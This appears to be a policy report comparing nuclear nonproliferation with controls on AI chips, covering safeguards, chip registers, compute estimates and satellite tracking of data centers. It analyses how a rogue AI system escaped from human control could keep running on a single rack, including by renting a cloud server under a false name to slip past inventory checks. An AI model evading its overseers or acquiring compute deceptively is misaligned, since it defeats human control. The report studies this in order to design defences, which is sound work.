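# Compute as the fissile material of AI: what nuclear nonproliferation can and cannot teach about denying compute to a rogue system

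## Background: how bombs depend on fissile material and AI depends on chips

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or to terrorists. Its main method is to control fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Many writers on artificial intelligence want governments to control AI chips in a similar way. These chips are processors built for AI work in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100, and they supply computing power, or compute. An advanced AI model takes a great deal of compute to make and some to run. An AI system that had escaped human control would also need compute, so denying it chips might be a way to stop it.

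In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe that nuclear bombs and large language models both require finite physical inputs, which few actors have been able to produce or assemble at scale. But they think the differences between the two technologies outweigh this similarity.

### Why the material is the hard part of a bomb

A bomb needs a design and fissile material, and the design is the easier of the two. The basic physics has been public for decades. The United States trusted its uranium design enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from the open literature, and they produced a credible one. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its budget on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the uranium and plutonium, and only about 4%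 on Los Alamos, which designed the weapons.

Uranium is mined as ore, which mills concentrate into an oxide powder called yellowcake. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 by turning the uranium into a gas and passing it through long chains of centrifuges, each of which separates the two isotopes very slightly. Enriched uranium is classed as low enriched if it contains less than 20% uranium-235 and highly enriched if it contains 20% or more. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%.

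Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done at the low percentages. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 4% uranium-235, a plant must remove about 825 of the uranium-238 atoms. Getting from 4% to 20% means removing another 140, and getting from 20% to 90% only about 27 more. This count ignores the uranium-235 that real plants also lose. So a state with a stock of reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb, and a state with 20% material has done nearly all of it.

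Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but inside a reactor a uranium-238 nucleus can absorb a neutron and decay, in two steps, into plutonium-239. The plutonium is mixed with intensely radioactive waste in the spent fuel, so a reprocessing plant has to separate it chemically behind heavy shielding. Whether a bomb-maker enriches uranium or produces plutonium, the work takes an industrial plant with special equipment and a large staff, running for months or years. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can find and monitor such a plant much more easily than a set of drawings.

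The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. It also uses a conversion time, which is how long a prepared state would need to turn the material into the finished metal components of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
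| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The significant quantity allows for losses in manufacture, so it is larger than the least material that could make a bomb, though people often confuse the two. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore adds that adopting the lower number would require the IAEA, which is chronically short of money, to inspect about twice as often. The threshold is therefore partly a budget decision, and anyone proposing an equivalent number for chips should expect to face the same decision.

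### The regime around the material

The Nonproliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Safeguards reached 190 states in 2024 (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept them only on particular items and facilities, and the five recognized weapon states voluntarily place some of their facilities under safeguards.

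Safeguards are based mainly on material accounting. A state declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they can count, weigh and sample themselves. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The method has to detect a state that diverts a significant quantity at once as well as one that diverts a little each month. According to the IAEA Bulletin (2022), inspectors visit mines, fuel factories, enrichment plants, reactors and waste sites, sometimes at very short notice.

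Accounting starts from what a state chooses to declare, so it can miss undeclared material. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi weapons program, the IAEA set out to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which states supply more information and give inspectors wider access.

Exporting countries have a separate system of controls. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and in response the main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on guidelines that list the nuclear materials, equipment and technology to be controlled and set the conditions buyers must meet. The group has no inspectors and is not based on a treaty, so it depends on members following the guidelines and on every capable supplier joining.

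Breakout time is the least time a state needs to make enough fissile material for one bomb. It does not include the time needed afterwards to shape the metal and build the weapon. It depends on how many centrifuges the state has, how good they are, and how much uranium it has already enriched and to what level. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited all of these to keep breakout time at about a year. The nonproliferation regime can succeed if breakout takes longer than other governments need to notice and act, even if a bomb remains possible.

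### From chip design to working model

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips but mostly leave manufacturing to others. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of the advanced ones. It prints the finest circuit layers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Each chip is then packaged with fast memory and installed in a server, in a data center that holds thousands of others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies design, lithography and fabrication as steps that a small number of actors dominate. Many countries, by contrast, have uranium ore, and the nuclear chokepoint comes later, at enrichment and reprocessing.

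The research group Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). A handful of companies use a large part of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures their compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. It estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million), drawing 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit together used about 6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their share from cloud companies, so two of the leading developers already depend on other companies for access to their compute.

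The chips are used to produce a model, which is a neural network. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets those weights. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. The result is a file of finished weights. Running the model is called inference. The chips load the weights, take in a question or a task, and compute an answer piece by piece.

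Total compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, complains that companies know how many FLOP their frontier models take to train and could publish the figures, but the public mostly has to rely on estimates. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Outside estimates for the largest 2026 models are higher. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, guessed about 10^27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos based on the company's overall supply of compute, and Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimated 1.3×10^27.

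Then in December 2026 Anthropic released a lower figure. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company disclosed that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Nesov replied there that, because the disclosure said "most", Mythos and its sibling Fable could have used more, but also cut an earlier estimate for Anthropic's mid-sized models by about half. The disclosure deserves more weight than the guesses because it comes from the people who ran the training. A strong 2026 model probably takes about 10^26 FLOP or somewhat less, and the very largest probably take a few to ten times as much.

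### Training needs a fleet, and one copy needs a rack

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training, and in practice a training run might get 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes nearly 8,000 chip-years. To finish in three months, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000, close to a fifth of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. The chips also need fast links between them, because at each step of training they process different pieces of data, pool the results and update one shared set of weights. Training for longer reduces the number of chips needed, but only helps a little. Epoch AI estimates that longer training time accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but a developer with 100 chips would need almost 80 years to train the smaller of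 these two models, which would be useless by then.

Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it. Nesov estimates that the largest 2026 models have 10 trillion weights, of which about 1.3 trillion are used to produce any one token (a word or piece of a word). Each active weight requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2.6×10^12. At 60 tokens per second, the copy needs around 1.6×10^14 operations per second, less than a single H100 can deliver. The compute used for training could keep that copy writing for about 250,000 years. This somewhat understates the compute a working AI agent needs, because it reads far more than it writes and reading takes compute too. But even if it needed a hundred times as much, the training compute could run it for about 2,500 years.

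Memory capacity, rather than arithmetic speed, determines the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. A model with ten trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes at least 63 of them, plus a few more to store intermediate results as it runs. One of Nvidia's newer racks, with about 14 terabytes, can hold the whole model. Once the model is loaded, the same hardware can serve many conversations at once. Smaller models need far less memory.

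Inference uses a lot of compute only in bulk. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference because so many people were using the models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research, which included training. Stewart (2026), in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that the world's chips might support in the near future, if the agents run on cheap models. Chips that serve separate copies don't need to be in the same building, unlike the chips in a training run.

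### What it would mean to starve a rogue system

In this report, a rogue system is an AI system that acts against the will of the people responsible for it and outside their control. A model that misbehaves on its developer's servers is not yet rogue if the developer can still switch it off. A stolen model that obeys the thief is not rogue either, although the thief would still need chips to run it.

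The nuclear regime tries to prevent a weapon from being built by withholding fissile material at the stage where the need for it is greatest. A rogue AI system is already past that stage, because someone has trained it. If it has a copy of its own weights, it needs compute for inference to keep running, more inference compute to work at scale, and a training fleet only to build a stronger successor. On the figures above, it looks feasible for those who control chips to withhold a fleet of tens of thousands of linked chips, but much harder to withhold a rack. Sixty-three H100s are about one part in 100,000 of what the five big developers were using at the end of 2025. The share that one copy needs keeps shrinking, because the world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

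## Decide what in AI plays the part of fissile material

Anyone who wants to use the methods of nuclear nonproliferation to deny compute to a rogue system must first decide what to control. The choice was fairly easy for nuclear weapons because the physics was public and the fissile material was hard to make. AI offers more candidates. Training a model takes data, compute, skilled people and algorithms (the methods and code that turn data into a model), and it produces a file of weights that a thief can steal. Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons disagree about which of these matches uranium, so they recommend different controls.

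The general comparison between AI and nuclear technology became popular before most people had thought about the details. In 2023 leading machine learning scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a counterpart of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants. Either kind of agency would still need something in AI that it could count.

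Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with being among the first to point out, in 2018, that compute matters for AI governance. Their 2024 paper has an appendix on what they call the compute-uranium analogy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) turned the analogy into a policy goal by proposing that states treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium.

### The case for controlling compute

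Sastry and colleagues recommend compute as the thing to govern because it has four useful properties.

Detectability is how easily an outsider can notice something. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building that may cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts. Only about 140 data centers of that size existed in 2023.

Excludability is how well the holder of a resource can keep a particular user from using it. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, cut its network connection, or remove a hacker once they notice the intrusion. A chip that is busy with one person's work also can't do someone else's. Published algorithms are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

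Quantifiability is how well something can be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up the speed and memory of each type. Research talent has no comparable unit.

Supply chain concentration is how few suppliers an input has. The most advanced chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center graphics processors for AI. Chips look easier to control than nuclear technology in this respect, because some steps in making an AI chip have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use good the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59.

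Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to training, and the trained model itself, on all four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

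These ratings come from people who favor governing compute, and they fit large amounts of compute better than small ones. The same paper warns that a single copy of a model needs so little compute that outsiders would find it extremely hard to tell which computers it is running on. Excludability suffers less than detectability at small scale, because an owner can unplug one rack as easily as a thousand, but only if the owner knows that something is wrong.

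Controlling compute is also worthwhile only if compute makes a large difference to what AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests, and note that leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. They compare compute's effect on AI capability to how the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield.

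This comparison overstates the case for chips in one respect. Below a certain mass, fissile material can't produce a nuclear explosion, whereas a developer with half the compute can still train a somewhat weaker model. The correlation also describes existing models, so a planner can't use it to predict how much compute a dangerous capability will need in three years, after better methods have lowered the requirement.

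### Three ways to match AI to uranium

Sastry and colleagues give two versions of the analogy in their appendix. Their diagram compares the path from ore through yellowcake to enriched uranium with the path from raw materials through chips to a trained model, which falls below or above some level of capability. Here chips correspond to yellowcake, and the model corresponds to enriched uranium. In a footnote, they concede that the match is inexact, because chips do the processing and data is what they process. On that view, a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant. Hendrycks and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the chip is the enriched uranium.

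Treating chips like enriched uranium means keeping track of where each one is. Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers of high-end chips to get a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Enforcement officers would visit data centers to compare the chips with the records, and tamper-evident cameras would help confirm that the chips stayed there. Inspectors would also verify that owners had decommissioned their obsolete chips, to prevent secret resale. Because chips are designed, manufacturers could also give them security features that uranium can't have. A chip's firmware (the code closest to the hardware) could report roughly where the chip is, or shut it down unless a trusted authority kept renewing its permission to run.

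Hendrycks and colleagues aim these controls at terrorist groups and small pariah states. To keep AI systems themselves under control, they rely mainly on training, containment and monitoring. Using chip tracking against a rogue system therefore extends their proposal to a case they did not design it for.

**Chips can be compared to centrifuges.** An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material with the same machines, so inspectors care about how many centrifuges it has and how it uses them. A data center can likewise use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. This version of the analogy supports monitoring a data center's capacity and how it is used. Sastry and colleagues discuss options including mandatory reports of large training runs, physical limits on how many chips an operator can link together, and ways to check what chips are doing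 without exposing users' data.

It also gives AI a rough equivalent of breakout time. By the earlier estimate, about 32,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. A government that needs three months to notice and respond should therefore worry about any unmonitored group of at least that many chips. The calculation leaves out control of the feed. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium as well as centrifuges, which make nothing without it. That safeguard is harder to apply to AI chips because their feed is data, much of it from the public internet.

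**Weights as enriched uranium.** If the trained model is the dangerous product, the first job is to guard its weights. Sastry and colleagues admit that the release of weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Leaked bomb designs haven't caused much proliferation, because building a bomb still requires fissile material. Published weights let someone with moderate skill in machine learning skip the expensive training, and a thief can copy unpublished weights without removing the original.

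In another way, weights are less dangerous than highly enriched uranium, which needs no more centrifuges once it has left the plant. Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, so defenders get a second chance to act after a theft. This makes weights more like reactor fuel, which is useless without a reactor, than like bomb material. But a rack of chips is smaller and less conspicuous than a reactor.

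### What to do about a stolen server

Suppose thieves take one server with eight H100s from a data center. An official who thinks of chips as enriched uranium would treat this as the loss of eight controlled items. The official would report the loss, circulate the serial numbers, alert customs, ask how the thieves got past the guards, and keep the case open until someone found the chips.

An official who thinks of AI chips as centrifuges would judge a theft of eight chips by what they can do. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on them would take about 1,000 years, so the theft hardly matters on its own. The official would look for a pattern of thefts, because a thousand like this one by the same group would supply a useful training cluster.

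An official worried about weights asks what was on the stolen server's drives. If they were blank or well encrypted, the loss is only financial. If they held a usable copy of an advanced model, the theft is an emergency, and getting the server back the next day would not end it, because the thieves could have copied the file overnight. For the future, this official would recommend encryption and fewer stored copies rather than better locks and serial numbers.

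For a rogue system, the chips and the weights have to be considered together, because a stolen server that holds a model's weights can also run the model if it is small enough. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, enough for a model of about a trillion weights at half a byte each. The ten-trillion-weight model described earlier needs at least 63 H100s.

Now suppose nobody steals the server, and a rogue system instead rents it from a cloud company under a false name. Every chip is still at its registered location, so an inventory check finds nothing wrong. The server's eight chips are far too few to set off an alarm designed for big training runs. The cloud company might catch the system by checking who its customers are or what they are running, but inspectors who count uranium have little experience with such checks. A planner who treats chips only as enriched uranium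 would probably overlook this route.

### What chip inspections could borrow from nuclear ones

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied how states check each other's compliance with nuclear agreements and asked how much would carry over to rules on AI training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips.

Baker finds that the nuclear and AI fields have much in common. In both, the same equipment serves permitted and forbidden purposes, and inspectors have to work close to secrets. The rules must cover companies as well as governments, and may have to withstand a state that tries hard to cheat. Both fields also benefit from verified accounts of a physical item, such as uranium or high-end chips.

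Most of the differences make inspection harder for AI. States negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative when Baker wrote. Enrichment scatters telltale particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent. AI inspectors may also have to detect violations with limited access to code, hardware or models, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do. Concentration of supply is the one difference that makes inspection easier for AI. Baker leaves open whether inspecting the necessary amount of equipment would be affordable, and whether inspectors could do their job without seeing valuable trade secrets.

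Baker is still cautiously optimistic. He counts a difficulty as manageable if states adopted a nuclear inspection system that worked despite a difficulty at least as bad. The strongest nuclear systems have no known major failures, although weaker predecessors missed secret programs such as Iraq's. Baker thinks the main obstacles to checking AI chips could become manageable if engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and if states set up a limited inspection system early, with the authority to expand it quickly. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nonproliferation, provided that the rules cover only compute-intensive AI development in data centers.

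That proviso limits how useful the result is for planning against a rogue system. Baker considers states that have agreed to inspections, and training runs that need thousands of chips. A rogue system won't have agreed to inspections and may be able to run on a single rack of chips. Inspections would help indirectly, by ensuring that governments knew who was responsible for each large group of chips and whom to call to switch one off.

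### Objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The early works often focused on the 1940s, when some physicists tried to keep fission research secret and the United States proposed an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Later works more often drew on the IAEA, the Nonproliferation Treaty and arms control. Most works that considered an "IAEA for AI" also stressed its limits. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI changes faster than institutions do, private companies lead the field, and governments don't agree about the risks the way they did after Hiroshima.

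Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can also learn from nuclear failures and from places where the analogy fits poorly. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A chip-control plan run by the country with the most chips could meet the same suspicion. The 43 works are not a representative sample of expert opinion, because Hatz left out writing that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and writing that made no recommendations for AI. These exclusions probably favor people who find the comparison worth making.

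In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nothing in AI plays the part of fissile material, because no input is as easy to keep from others as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite tight controls, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They add that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the value of AI rises by degrees.

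They make uranium sound easier to control than it is. The AI Frontiers article says that nuclear technology depends on geographically concentrated raw materials, but fissile material is scarce because enrichment plants are hard to build and run, not because ore is rare. Advanced chips are scarce for much the same reason. North Korea also evaded nuclear controls, building up its program partly through illegal procurement networks. Horowitz and Kahn are more convincing when they say that chip controls work only temporarily. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, whereas physics sets a minimum for the fissile material in a bomb.

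Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to the broader effect of nuclear analogies on AI policy. She observes that the nuclear comparison seems to have prevailed over at least fifty others and now appears throughout government rhetoric. In 2024 a US commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She accepts that the command and control comparison helps up to a point, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide similarly alone to release a model. But a released model does harm later, through the people who misuse it, rather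 than directly as a nuclear launch does. She quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve.

Defenders of chip controls can reply that they borrow much less than this. Hatz reads Sastry and colleagues as adapting the logic of input control, which means finding a hard-to-obtain physical input and governing access to it. They don't propose to copy the whole nuclear regime, and a government can keep a register of chips without joining a race to build advanced AI. This answers Gibbons's complaint about the Manhattan Project, but not her point about release. If a company publishes the weights of a capable model, anyone can get the model without the chips used to train it, and a rogue copy wouldn't need to steal its own weights.

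A plan that borrows only the logic of input control can also start without a treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. For chips, starting at home suits the United States. If Epoch AI is right that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the country, American law alone could cover most of it.

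## Count and locate chips that can be used again and again

A government that decides to control chips must then find out how many exist and where they are. International inspectors have done the equivalent job for uranium and plutonium for more than sixty years. They use one set of methods to check the material a state declares and another to look for material it has hidden.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

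Accounting for declared material works much like a shop's stocktaking. The operator starts from the last count, adds what has arrived since and subtracts what has left. Then the plant's staff measure what is actually there, and IAEA inspectors check a sample of it with their own instruments. Inspectors call the gap between the two figures material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

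Even when no material has been diverted, the gap between a plant's records and its measurements is rarely zero. Uranium and plutonium pass through as powders, liquids and gases, some of which stick to the pipes, and every instrument has some error. A reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be out by 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. So inspectors judge whether a gap is larger than measurement error can explain. They also seal containers they have measured so that they don't have to measure them again, and Baker notes that they check the plant's layout as well as its contents. Finished fuel is easier to account for because it comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count.

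None of this finds a plant that the state never declared. To find one, according to Baker, the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and its own limited information, and then investigates the suspect site. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there with a cotton cloth and send it to a laboratory, which looks for microscopic particles of uranium and measures their isotopes. In 2003, samples from Iran turned out to contain highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared. Iran said the uranium came from contaminated centrifuge parts it had imported, and the IAEA later concluded that this probably explained most of it, but the samples still gave inspectors something specific to ask about.

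### What a chip register would need

Chips are more like fuel assemblies than like powder, because each one is a separate object with a serial number. The chip equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) should therefore be exactly zero. If a register lists 100,000 chips at a site and inspectors find 99,990, ten chips are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference.

The simplest way to count and locate chips needs no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would have data center operators register their chips and report any resale, much as Hendrycks and colleagues would. Inspectors would then visit to check for a random sample of the listed chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in under a year, given the political will. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous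 AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) likewise see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centers, but they give a low readiness rating to location checks built into the chips.

The smaller the loss inspectors want to catch, the more chips they must check. Suppose they visit a site with 100,000 declared chips and want a 95% chance of noticing that some are missing. If 1,000 are missing, checking about 300 serial numbers at random is enough. If 63 are missing, enough H100s to run the ten-trillion-weight model described earlier, they need to check about 4,600. If a single server of eight chips is missing, they need to check about 31,000, so they might as well check every chip.

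Inspectors also have to check that each object matches its label. An operator could sell a working chip and leave a dead one in the casing. To detect this, inspectors could time a test calculation on the chip or verify its identity using a secret key stored in the hardware. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined attack by one of the most capable states. If the operator might remove chips between visits and return them in time for the next one, the site would also need cameras and controls at its perimeter.

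The register should begin at the factory, because one that relied only on owners would miss any chip whose owner didn't report it. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers report what they make and whom they sell it to, and that inspectors compare those reports with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large users. A false entry would then have to match the records of several other companies. The volume of data is modest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026. That is under 9,000 new serial numbers a day, a volume any parcel company could easily track.

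Scrapping looks like the weakest point. An owner could report that 1,000 chips had failed and sell them to someone who didn't want to appear in the register. Nuclear operators could similarly write material off as waste, and the IAEA stops tracking waste only when the material in it can't practicably be recovered. Chip owners could be required to keep every dead chip until an inspector has checked its number against the register and watched it being shredded. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% annual failure rate would mean 5,000 scrapped chips a year, so inspectors would need to monitor disposal as closely as the site's main entrance.

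### How many chips there are

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running, depending on whether chips take three or six months to install. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by then, which happens to be close to the number of H100-equivalents sold.

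This installed base tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that trend holds through 2026, companies will add about 33 million H100-equivalents during the year, bringing the total to a little over 50 million.

Fast growth makes it worthwhile to start with new chips even if the old ones are hard to trace. At this rate, chips sold after the register opened would supply about 60% of the world's AI compute within a year and about 85% within two. The same growth supports Barnett and colleagues' warning that tracking will only become harder with delay. A register that opened at the end of 2025 would have had 20 million H100-equivalents of old chips to trace, while one that opens at the end of 2026 will have more than 50 million.

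These totals are good enough for studying the industry but much too rough for an inspector. Epoch AI pieces them together from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and its *AI Chip Sales* gives most estimates a 90% range whose top is about twice its bottom. Even a 5% error in the total would be a million H100-equivalents, about thirty times the fleet needed to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in three months. The manufacturers know what they shipped, so a register would first require them to hand over their sales records.

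A few companies own most of the old chips, which would make them easier to trace. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Those five could probably list their chips fairly quickly. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese buyers and a large group listed only as "Other" in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. That breakdown excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 3% of the world total.

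### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Unlike fissile material, chips emit no radiation, and swabbing an empty server room can't show that they were ever there. But they use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so a large data center needs equipment that a satellite can photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centers lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

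Epoch's researchers get their first leads from sources such as company announcements, the news and social media, and then study local permits and satellite images. They count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate the power supply and the number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. They have also made mistakes. They first took the coolers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

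Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute when it launched in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a range of 30% to 79% because nobody knows the world total precisely. The largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate.

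Epoch, a research group with no legal powers, has located nearly half of the world's AI compute, and a government that could demand records should do much better. But Epoch mostly studies owners who aren't hiding, who apply for permits, issue press releases and put their cooling units outdoors. Even some of these owners' buildings are hard to identify from above. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside and can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements, and as one of several tools for verifying an AI agreement.

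Small sites are the bigger problem. Epoch AI concedes that it probably misses many data centers under 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. They cite estimates that some 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and that over 80% of data center electricity goes to work other than AI. A state could put 5,000 AI chips in one of those buildings with little visible change from outside. It might then link twenty such clusters over a network and train a model on 100,000 chips. Training across distant sites is harder than in one building, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to become practical for a government that can tolerate some extra cost. The work chips can do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same amount of power can run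 an increasingly capable hidden cluster.

For these reasons, governments would track chips from the factory onward and use the search for secret buildings as a backup. Searching for buildings may work if a rule applies only to very large sites, with more than about 50,000 chips. To find smaller unregistered sites, governments would depend mainly on informants and intelligence agencies, much as the IAEA does with undeclared plants. These sites would be harder to find than enrichment plants, which need unusual equipment and specialists, because a hidden room of AI servers looks like any other server room.

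### Chips multiplied by time

A chip can keep producing output, as a centrifuge does, whereas a lump of plutonium makes one bomb. Durability alone doesn't distinguish chips from fissile material, because plutonium in a vault also stays usable until someone burns it in a reactor or explodes it.

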